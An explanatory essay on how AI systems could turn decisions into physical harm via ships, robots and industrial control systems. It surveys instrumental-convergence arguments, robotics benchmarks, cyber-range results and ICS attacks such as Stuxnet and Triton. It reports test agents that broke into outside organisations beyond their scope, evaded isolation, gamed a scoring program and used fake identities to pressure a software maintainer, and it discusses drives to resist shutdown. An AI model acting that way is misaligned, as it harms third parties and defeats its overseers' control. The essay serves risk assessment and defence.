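# Could an AI system cause catastrophe by directing ships, industry and space mining, and what limits would prevent it?

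## How can an AI system's decision become a physical operation?

An AI system is software that makes decisions, whether it is a single model or many copies working together. To carry cargo, dig ore or shut a valve, it needs a machine that accepts its commands, and that machine needs fuel, spare parts and a person or another machine to repair it. Whether an AI system could cause a physical catastrophe therefore depends partly on its goals and partly on much ordinary equipment.

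For example, a freighter in mid-ocean might be carrying electrical transformers to a power company while an AI system with the task of expanding a data centre is short of the transformers it needs. The system has only a network connection. The data centre would open sooner if the ship docked at a different port, but several steps would have to succeed between the system's decision to divert it and the change of course.

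### The chain from goal to effect

A goal here is a state of the world that a system's behaviour tends to bring about. The word doesn't imply feeling or awareness. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies it in the same functional sense to corporations and to any AI system whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

The system has to turn the goal into a plan that specifies another port, an arrival date, a crane crew on the quay, and lorries to take the transformers away. Plans fail on details like these: if the harbour is too shallow for the ship, the operation fails even if everything else went well.

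The plan needs authority, which is technical or legal permission to have a command carried out. A password that opens the ship's network gives technical authority, but a stolen one gives no legal authority. A charterer, the customer who hires the ship, has legal authority to name the port under the contract. Even when an order is valid, the captain can refuse it because it would endanger the ship.

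Next, the command has to reach the machine. The controller is whatever sends commands to the machine's working parts, and it can be a person, a fixed program or an AI system. A ship's rudder can have several controllers. A helmsman can turn the wheel, or an autopilot can hold a heading, and in principle an AI system could choose that heading. The AI system would no longer control the rudder if its satellite link failed or a sailor switched to hand steering.

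An actuator is a device that turns a command into motion, force, heat or flow. On the freighter, hydraulic steering gear turns the rudder and a fuel valve sets the engine's power. Actuators also limit what any controller can do, since a command to the rudder cannot lift a container. The diversion stops if a pump in the steering gear fails, just as it does if the order is refused.

A ship turns slowly after a command, and wind and current push it off course, so the controller has to detect and correct the error. Chin and colleagues divide this work into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. Sensor readings can be distorted or late, decisions can stall, and interventions can happen at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Chin and colleagues also require the system to have enough power, reach and speed to deal with whatever disturbs the plan.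 Cyberneticists, who study control through feedback, call this requisite variety. For example, a system that can set a heading but cannot put out an engine-room fire has very little requisite variety.

Finally, a physical operation needs supplies and maintenance to continue. A freighter burns fuel every hour, and its engineers clean, adjust and replace parts throughout a voyage. A single diversion may end before a lack of fuel or maintenance stops the ship. To keep using a ship for a year, an AI system would need fuel deliveries, a repair yard and a crew willing to work, or machines that could replace all of them.

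A break at any point in the chain stops the operation if it comes in time and the system has no substitute for the missing link. A loaded ship keeps moving long after its engine stops, and a system that loses access to one freighter may find another. Breaking the chain also does not always return control of the ship to its crew. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, an intrusion could fail to divert the freighter but leave its steering computers disabled.

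### Four routes to the use of an asset

An AI system with only a network connection starts without authority over the freighter. There are four ways to gain the use of a ship or any other asset:

- The owner gives it: a shipping company lets the AI system plan routes and send them to the bridge.
- The system breaks in: it takes over the office account that issues sailing orders.
- The system deceives the people who run the asset: it sends the captain a forged message in the charterer's name.
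- The system pays: it charters the ship through a broker and names the port itself.

The routes combine easily, as when a deceived clerk supplies the password for a break-in. Only breaking in requires hacking skill. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, confined to an isolated machine with only a text interface. He thought it might still persuade its handlers to release it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, likewise argues that a system with no robotic body could do great damage by manipulating people. In both cases, people take the steps the system cannot take itself, including physical ones.

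When a company gives an AI system control, there is no hostile act for a guard to detect. The outcome then depends on how the system uses that control.

### Why a harmless goal could lead to seizure

The usual explanation for why an AI system with an ordinary task might take somebody else's ship is instrumental goals, which a system pursues only as means to something else. In one old illustration, the goal is pure mathematics and all the harm comes from the means. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces the idea "possibly" to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research.

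In the best-known version of the idea, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. It turns first the Earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. He argued that an artificial intellect need not share human motives, and that a well-meaning team could make this kind of mistake when designing its goal.

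*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present in a system unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Its example is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while switched off, so plans that keep it running score higher. More computing power helps it play, so plans that capture other machines also score higher. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) lists space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter as resources useful for almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds money, which would let the robot follow the same drive lawfully by buying chess books and hiring tutors.

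In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, jefftk (2017) collected several of these stories and complained that he had never seen one where he could say how it would actually happen. The complaint is fair, because the paperclip story goes from goal to effect without explaining authority, actuators and supply, where most of the practical obstacles lie. The story's claim about incentives can be assessed separately.

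Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the claim into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent has a pool of resources, allocates some to each region and chooses an action there. The resources determine which actions are open, and actions can consume or produce resources. The agent's utility, the number that ranks outcomes, is a sum over the final states of the regions:

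U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

By definition, the agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region.

The proof uses what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that requires some resources, causes no permanent loss of resources and at some step yields new ones. They compare it to building solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate enough to replace it. Let u be the highest utility the agent can achieve elsewhere with nothing from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere with utility greater than u, then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i, even though the agent is indifferent to that region. A further theorem covers an agent that places some value on the region. If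 Δ is the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility, the result still holds whenever the better strategy has utility greater than u + Δ.

Let the freighter be region i, and suppose, using invented numbers, that the data-centre system can reach a utility of 100 without the transformers and 130 with them. If the state of the ship can change the system's utility by at most 20, the gain of 30 is larger, so every optimal strategy draws on the ship. If that limit is 40, the theorem no longer guarantees this. A little concern for the ship's owners therefore doesn't protect them if the gain is large enough.

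Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the mathematics is not difficult, since extra resources only widen the choice of actions and so never hurt. The result depends mostly on the condition about permanent losses. The theorem does not apply to a diversion that ends with the coastguard boarding the ship and the system losing its own servers. Practical limits on machines, money and authority matter because they increase what the system would have to give up to take the ship.

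"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a toy example, the Bit Universe, to answer the idea that a powerful system would leave people alone. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds 0, 1 or X. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1, or the reverse. The agent's utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has zero weight and the others contain at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent burns its cells or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0. In either case, inhabitants who liked their own pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it.

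### Trade, and systems that maximise nothing

An AI system that needs a transformer can usually get one with fewer resources by trading for it than by seizing it. Hall and Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal, so capable systems would have reason to behave well. In response, Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree. In their model, the agent trades as long as trade yields more than force. They grant that this is a reasonable expectation of a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not of one far more powerful. They respond similarly to the suggestion that resources are too abundant to fight over. Richer supplies in the asteroid belt would not protect the Earth, since an agent could take both, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded.

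I think the objection that an AI system would do better to trade than to steal still holds for any system that depends on human crews, ports and repair yards. Such a system could charter a freighter for a fee, whereas stealing one would turn owners, insurers and navies against it.

 The objection holds for such a system, then, and payment is the route to expect of it first.

The model also assumes an agent that maximises a fixed utility function. Present systems learn their behaviour from data, and training does not necessarily make them maximise anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model cannot predict when an agent with limited abilities would start to seize resources. They maintain that a powerful system that only approximates maximisation would probably seize them if it could work out how. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for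 existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis that many different goals lead to the pursuit of power, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The freighter example supports his doubt, since a ship full of transformers is valuable to a system expanding a data centre but nearly useless to one that plays chess. Money and computer access serve far more goals, so the argument gives better grounds for expecting a system to gather those than to gather ships.

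The evidence so far is inconclusive. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its task but misses the purpose. The review found no clear example of full intentional power-seeking. The paper predates July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into outside computers and gathered infrastructure for general use. The agents did not seize any physical machinery.

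### One event, three causes

If the freighter turns, its track on the chart will look the same whether the AI system is misaligned, is obeying a malicious person, or has made a mistake.

A misaligned system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, and the diversion serves that goal. The paperclip story has been read as an example of two ways this can happen. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* notes that many readers took it to be about people specifying the wrong goal, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has said he meant that people specify one goal and the system's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans.

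An AI system that works exactly as designed could still cause catastrophe if its operator is malicious. Bengio considers this the simplest scenario to understand, since one or a few people with a destructive aim and access to a capable system would be enough. He describes a broader and less well understood set of circumstances in which a system adopts harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal.

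A mistake can happen even when neither the AI system nor anyone involved has a bad goal. The system may accept a false position as true, or confuse two ports with similar names. Chin and colleagues describe AI agents that inadvertently shut services down while working on Amazon's cloud software. Some cases could count as either a mistake or misalignment. Bengio imagines a system that is told to fix climate change and releases a virus against humanity because the instructions were unclear about what counts as harm.

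Which safeguards work depends partly on the cause. Better training may correct a misaligned system, but it does little to stop a criminal who runs his own model, and background checks on operators do nothing about a faulty position signal. A device that blocks any rudder command toward shallow water works in all three cases because it does not depend on why the command was sent. After the alarm, a system that made a mistake can resume the right course once somebody corrects its data, while a misaligned system or a malicious operator may try again another way.

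## What machines and physical operations do AI systems direct today?

Most machines that an AI system can direct today have up to three layers of control. A general model, the kind that also writes text and code, processes the instruction and camera images and produces a plan. A learned policy, a neural network trained on recordings of robot movement, turns the images and a short instruction into motion. A conventional low-level controller calculates joint angles and motor forces and corrects them many times a second. Roboticists call the general model System 2 and the learned policy System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for slow and fast thinking. Some call the low-level controller System 0.

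Suppose someone asks a robot to put a mug away. The general model identifies the mug and determines that the cupboard must be open first, the learned policy steers the gripper to the handle, and the low-level controller holds the arm steady under the weight. Not every robot has all three layers. A factory welding robot usually has only a fixed program and a low-level controller, and in several 2026 experiments the general model sent gripper positions to the low-level controller with no learned policy between them.

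The layers exist mainly because of speed. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimated that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 corrections a second. The general models tested produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model computed. Even so, no model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor. The models did better when they wrote a program to balance the robot, and the best of these programs kept a simulated four-legged robot steady for nearly two seconds.

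A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so it is a fairer test of a slow controller. On 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, general models that moved the arm directly succeeded in between 0 and 5.5% of attempts. Success rose sharply when a learned policy proposed movements and the general model could accept, change or replace them. But every combination did worse than the learned policy alone, partly because the models overrode good proposals. On three new tasks that the policy could not do at all, however, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion, so a general model adds most on tasks outside the policy's training.

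### Robot dogs, butter and drones

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much a general model helps people with little robotics experience. The company randomly split eight employees into two teams of four, gave one team access to its model Claude, and asked both to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's handset. They then had to connect their own computers, read the robot's sensors and write a control program, and finally make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

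The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half the time. Its lead was biggest in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where wrong information online misled the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The experiment shows that Claude helped, but only roughly how much, because it involved just two teams on one day and the participants used Claude daily at work.

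The team with Claude mistakenly told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

Less than a year later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without. It still failed to bring back the ball. It could place the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it controlled the push poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was physically capable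 of the task.

Butter-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by the company Andon Labs, tested whether general-purpose AI models could deliver butter in an office by controlling a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot had no arm and only had to drive. The models had to find the delivery, work out which bag probably held the butter, notice when the customer had moved, and wait until somebody had taken the butter. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Poor planning and poor spatial awareness were enough to cause failure even though the robot was very easy to drive. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested, so the 40% score does not show the limit of current models.

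For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on a harder job, flying a small drone through an office to find and follow a particular person. It divided the job into five parts and compared each model's work with programs its staff wrote with coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat those programs on four parts in its best run and on three parts on average. It was weakest at turning video into an accurate map of the rooms. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the staff's program did, but it could not fly between rooms and once flew into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway.

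### Robot arms in 2026

In the largest change of 2026, a general model with no special training in robotics outperformed specialised robot policies on one of their own benchmarks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target for a simulated robot in RoboDojo, a set of 42 manipulation tasks. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts. The best of 40 public robot policies reached 19.34%, and the older GPT-5.5 reached 0.88%. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it received written task descriptions that the policies did not.

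Astra's success rate varied widely across tasks, which the average doesn't show. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block, a task on which no policy exceeded 1%. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at building a tower, compared with 78.7% for the best policy, and in one attempt it knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. It was also weak at catching moving objects and passing things between two hands.

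*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) raised the RoboDojo score to 81.9% by letting Astra study recorded demonstrations beforehand and giving it up to ten times the normal number of steps, so that it could correct its mistakes. An average attempt took more than three hours, and the simulation paused while the model computed.

In the same team's tests on eight real robots, Astra no longer had demonstrations, and every extra minute now wore out hardware and kept a person waiting with an emergency stop. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth using one robot arm in 2 of 4 trials, completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on one mobile robot, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and one handling trial took over an hour. In another trial, the joints of a robot hand stalled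 under load and heated to 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, compared nine general models on one real two-armed robot. Each combination of model and setting had 20 trials at each of six tasks, with at most 40 actions per trial. The best models averaged scores of 45 to 48%, mostly from partial credit for unfinished tasks. In 180 trials at standing two bottles upright, the models stood up one bottle six times and never both. Some errors could not be undone, such as when a gripper squeezed a pen lid and shot it out of reach.

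Record scores on these tasks doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but this estimate is based on a handful of record-setting models over four months. The trend can't continue for long on this test, since one more doubling would bring the best models almost to the maximum score. A harder set of tasks would show whether the improvement extends to plugs, cloth and bottles.

Leet and colleagues passed the models' commands through two fixed checks before they reached the motors. One kept every command within the arms' operating limits, and the other restricted how far an arm could move in a single action. Such checks were warranted because Zhang and colleagues had stopped their tests on real arms after 33 trials, when Astra's unsafe commands had damaged equipment.

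### Which layer limits performance?

When handling objects, AI systems are now weakest at turning a sensible plan into accurate movement at a useful speed. *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot policies that learn from examples, included a small test in which Astra wrote its own program to stream positions to two real arms 30 times a second, then planned movements of one to three seconds at a time. Astra was a capable planner, but physical execution limited its performance, and policies made for the robot still executed movements better.

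Those policies are fast, but as *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) points out, their training limits how well they cope with unfamiliar tasks and places. Combining a policy with a general model helps if the general model can see and correct what the policy is about to do. In one RoboDojo comparison in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a learned policy alone succeeded 6.91% of the time and Astra alone 15.56%. When Astra only set subgoals and left the movements to the policy, success was 5.83%. It rose to 25.83% when Astra reviewed the policy's proposed movements four at a time, and to 54.17% when Astra had also studied demonstrations. That last gain took about seven times as much model input and output.

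Poor spatial reasoning still seriously limits how well general models can direct mobile robots. When Berman and colleagues put models in charge of a real robot dog, none could complete one loop of an office corridor. One model saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot towards the glass until somebody stopped it. The low-level controller caused few of these failures, and engineers have built good controllers for decades. In the robot-arm tests, the controller's fixed limits prevented some of the harm that the layers above it could have done.

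Poor perception also affects safety. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home. The results do show that a model's good behavior in text is weak evidence of how it will behave when controlling a robot.

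### Mines, railways, ports and taxis

Far larger machines already run without drivers, using narrower software. In the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto began using driverless haul trucks in 2008. Each carries more than 200 tonnes of rock. A central program assigns each truck places to load and tip, and the truck follows a digital map of the mine's roads, steering by satellite positioning and detecting obstacles with radar and lasers. A person still operates the digger that fills it. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, can stop or redirect the trucks, and workers in the pit carry radio devices that stop any truck nearby. A truck also stops by itself if it loses its network connection.

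Rio Tinto's ore trains have run without drivers since 2018, when the first of them carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore 280 km to the coast. Controllers in Perth set the route and can order a stop, while separate protection equipment applies the brakes if a train exceeds its speed limit. A heavy train is hard to stop once these measures fail. In November 2018, a conventional BHP train in the same region rolled away after its driver climbed down to inspect it. It ran about 90 km with nobody aboard before controllers switched the points to derail it. Controllers would have the same last resort with an automated train.

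Ports began automating earlier. In 1993, Rotterdam opened a container terminal where driverless vehicles carried containers between the quay and the stacks. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, counted 53 automated terminals in 2021, with about 4% of the world's container capacity. Scheduling software decides which crane moves which container. Operators in a control room take over a crane when a container or lorry is out of position. In many terminals, opening a gate to the automated yard stops the machines behind it.

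Robotaxis work on public roads, which are much less orderly. The driving software of Waymo, the largest American operator, learned from data, as robot policies do, but it only drives. When the car flags a confusing scene, remote staff answer its query and can suggest a path, while the car still steers and brakes. A passenger can ask the car to pull over, and police or fire crews can move it by driving it manually.

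These operations work with less capable software because their owners have simplified the surroundings or limited the task. Mines keep other traffic off the haul roads, and ports fence their yards. Similarly, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that robots that handle objects rarely work commercially outside places such as warehouses, where the setting is stable and the task is simple.

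### How many machines are there?

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Factories installed 542,000 that year. Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement, such as a weld, without direction from a general-purpose AI model. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, many of them to laboratories and for demonstrations. By then, mines had a few thousand driverless haul trucks, and Waymo had roughly 2,500 driverless cars.

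Price limits the number of robots in use more than ability does. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Cheaper AI models alone would not change this much. The lowest model cost per completed step in Leet and colleagues' tests fell by a factor of 6.2 in four months, but the cost of the arms, motors and maintenance did not change.

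### What does a general AI system run, and what does it leave alone?

In experiments, general-purpose AI systems now run robot arms, robot dogs and small drones from start to finish, usually slowly and with a person ready to cut the power. Simple handling of rigid objects is closest to practical use. A factory that can wait several minutes for each movement has little reason to choose a general-purpose model over a cheaper fixed program, but a laboratory whose tasks change constantly might have reason to.

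General models are more useful today in advisory work. They can write the program that connects a robot to its sensors, as in Project Fetch, or plan a route for people to check, as Claude has done for a rover on Mars. The person who approves the plan keeps authority over it, but that protection weakens if plans are too long or come too often for the person to read.

The haul trucks, ore trains and port cranes described here do not need a general model. Their owners automated them before capable general models existed, and the software that moves them, like a freighter's autopilot, cannot form a plan outside its task.

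Clumsy robot hands are therefore a poor measure of the danger from large machines. Berman and colleagues note that a model with access to a competent controller can act capably without driving a robot's joints itself. A haul truck already has such a controller, so an AI system that could send valid orders to the dispatch program could move a 200-tonne load without solving any problem of balance or grip. The obstacles would be getting access to that program, the truck's own stopping equipment and the human controllers in Perth.

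## Could an AI system break into industrial plants and infrastructure?

A mine's dispatch program, a refinery's valves and a city's water pumps all belong to industrial control systems, the computers and networks that run physical plant. Most owners separate these from the office network, where staff read email and pay invoices. An intruder usually starts in the office, although some small utilities leave control equipment reachable from the internet. To do lasting harm, the intruder generally has to get through five stages:

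1. Enter the office network.
2. Reach the industrial control system.
3. Understand the physical process well enough to know which commands would harm it.
4. Defeat the safety system, separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when the process crosses a limit, whatever the main controller commands.
5. Cause damage that outlasts repair.

Stolen records and lost production can make an attack expensive even if it stops at an early stage. A catastrophe would require the later stages, but most published tests of AI systems cover the earlier ones.

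### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The control network had no internet connection, so the program spread on USB drives and contractors' computers until one of them carried it inside. It attacked only the particular arrangement of equipment at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens kept showing normal values. An earlier version had attacked the equipment that protected the centrifuges from too much gas pressure.

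Writing Stuxnet required an engineer's knowledge of one plant, including how its centrifuges were grouped and what speeds their rotors could stand. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had rehearsed the attack on centrifuges of the same type. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the attack broke about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the plant's total. But Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Stuxnet completed the first four stages and only part of the fifth.

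Triton, the malware that intruders installed at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, targeted the plant's safety system. The intruders had probably been in the company's network since 2014. Staff had left a physical key on the safety controllers in the position that permits reprogramming. The intruders reached these controllers and tried to add code that would let them change how the controllers behaved. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant in June and again in August. Investigators found the malware after the second shutdown.

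Nobody was harmed, and the equipment survived. If the intruders had succeeded, a further attack on the ordinary controls could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. The US Treasury later linked Triton to a Russian government research institute. Both operations apparently had state funding and years of preparation, so an AI system would matter most if it could do the same work without a state's money or years to prepare.

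### Entering an office network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an entire attack. Its office range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

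The range starts with the attacker already inside the network, so the results mostly measure how far a model can spread from there. The simulated network also has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended company.

Later evidence on defended targets is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In tests by the security company Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks among the shorter tasks but had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evading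 detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both findings could be true, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. OpenAI's finding is probably more relevant to a typical factory or water utility, because few of them are fully hardened.

Developers can monitor or block dangerous requests only while a model runs on computers they control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither open-weight model finished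 The Last Ones, and AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match closed models' large jump in April.

### Agents that entered real systems without permission

AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined it. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

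The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Another case of unauthorised access that year involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident in its own tests, which covered 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities online and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others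 on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI points out that the prompt did specify which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. AISI found no real-world harm from the runs, but in several cases the agent's success depended on whether a person was alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped it.

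No known report describes an agent moving machinery in any of these incidents. AISI's investigation provides some evidence that none did, but for the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, the only evidence is the lack of a report. The agents in the Hugging Face and AISI tests were assigned hacking exercises, and controlling a pump or a crane would not have helped solve them. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether such agents could operate industrial equipment. They do show that an agent with a harmless task can attack outsiders' computers to complete it, as expected from the argument about instrumental goals.

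### Reaching the control system

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial controls. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the part that resembles an office network, so the failure was weak evidence about its industrial skills. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May, the first time any model had done so.

A success rate of 3 in 10 would offer little protection if failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A defender who notices the first attempt and closes the way in can prevent the other four, so it matters that Astra improved so little at evading detection.

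In January 2026, an unknown intruder used AI models to break into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated the attack and reported in *AI in the Breach* that it found no evidence that the intruder got from there into the plant's systems. The intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the collected data. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but within hours Claude had found a server that linked the office to the plant's monitoring system, identified it as important and begun looking for a way in. It tried many likely passwords, and all of them failed.

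Claude also wrote the 17,000-line program at the centre of the intrusion and revised it as parts failed. The techniques were already public, and Dragos found nothing new in them that was specific to industrial systems. It also does not see attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. Experts at a July 2025 meeting, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), had called attackers' use of AI "incremental, not transformative". The techniques used in Monterrey fit that judgement, but an intruder with no apparent industrial knowledge still found the plant's monitoring system and made a serious attempt to enter it.

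AI models have gone further in a laboratory. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built an isolated network in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robot arm. The models knew the network's boundaries but had no engineering documents. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), they met all eight of the firm's attack objectives. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. In the final test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

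In another test, a model found that one server had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Shared connections like these can allow common-cause failure, in which one fault or intrusion makes many machines fail at once. The model worked out that it could send commands to the controllers while showing operators false readings, much as Stuxnet did.

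The models relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's own commands, so the results apply best to plants with equally loose security. Some protections worked, at least for a time. Firewalls slowed the models, one controller initially rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models also needed a person's approval before any physical action and, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, before each use of a security flaw. The test measured technical skill under supervision, with no guard trying to stop the attack.

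Planning an attack is easier than carrying one out. The security firm Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems using information it supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts. *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives a much lower rate of full success for the same three models, between 17.9% and 31.9%. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the model did not have. Frenos, Dragos and Booz Allen all sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to publicize the danger, although each also reported results that make it look smaller.

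### Understanding the physical process

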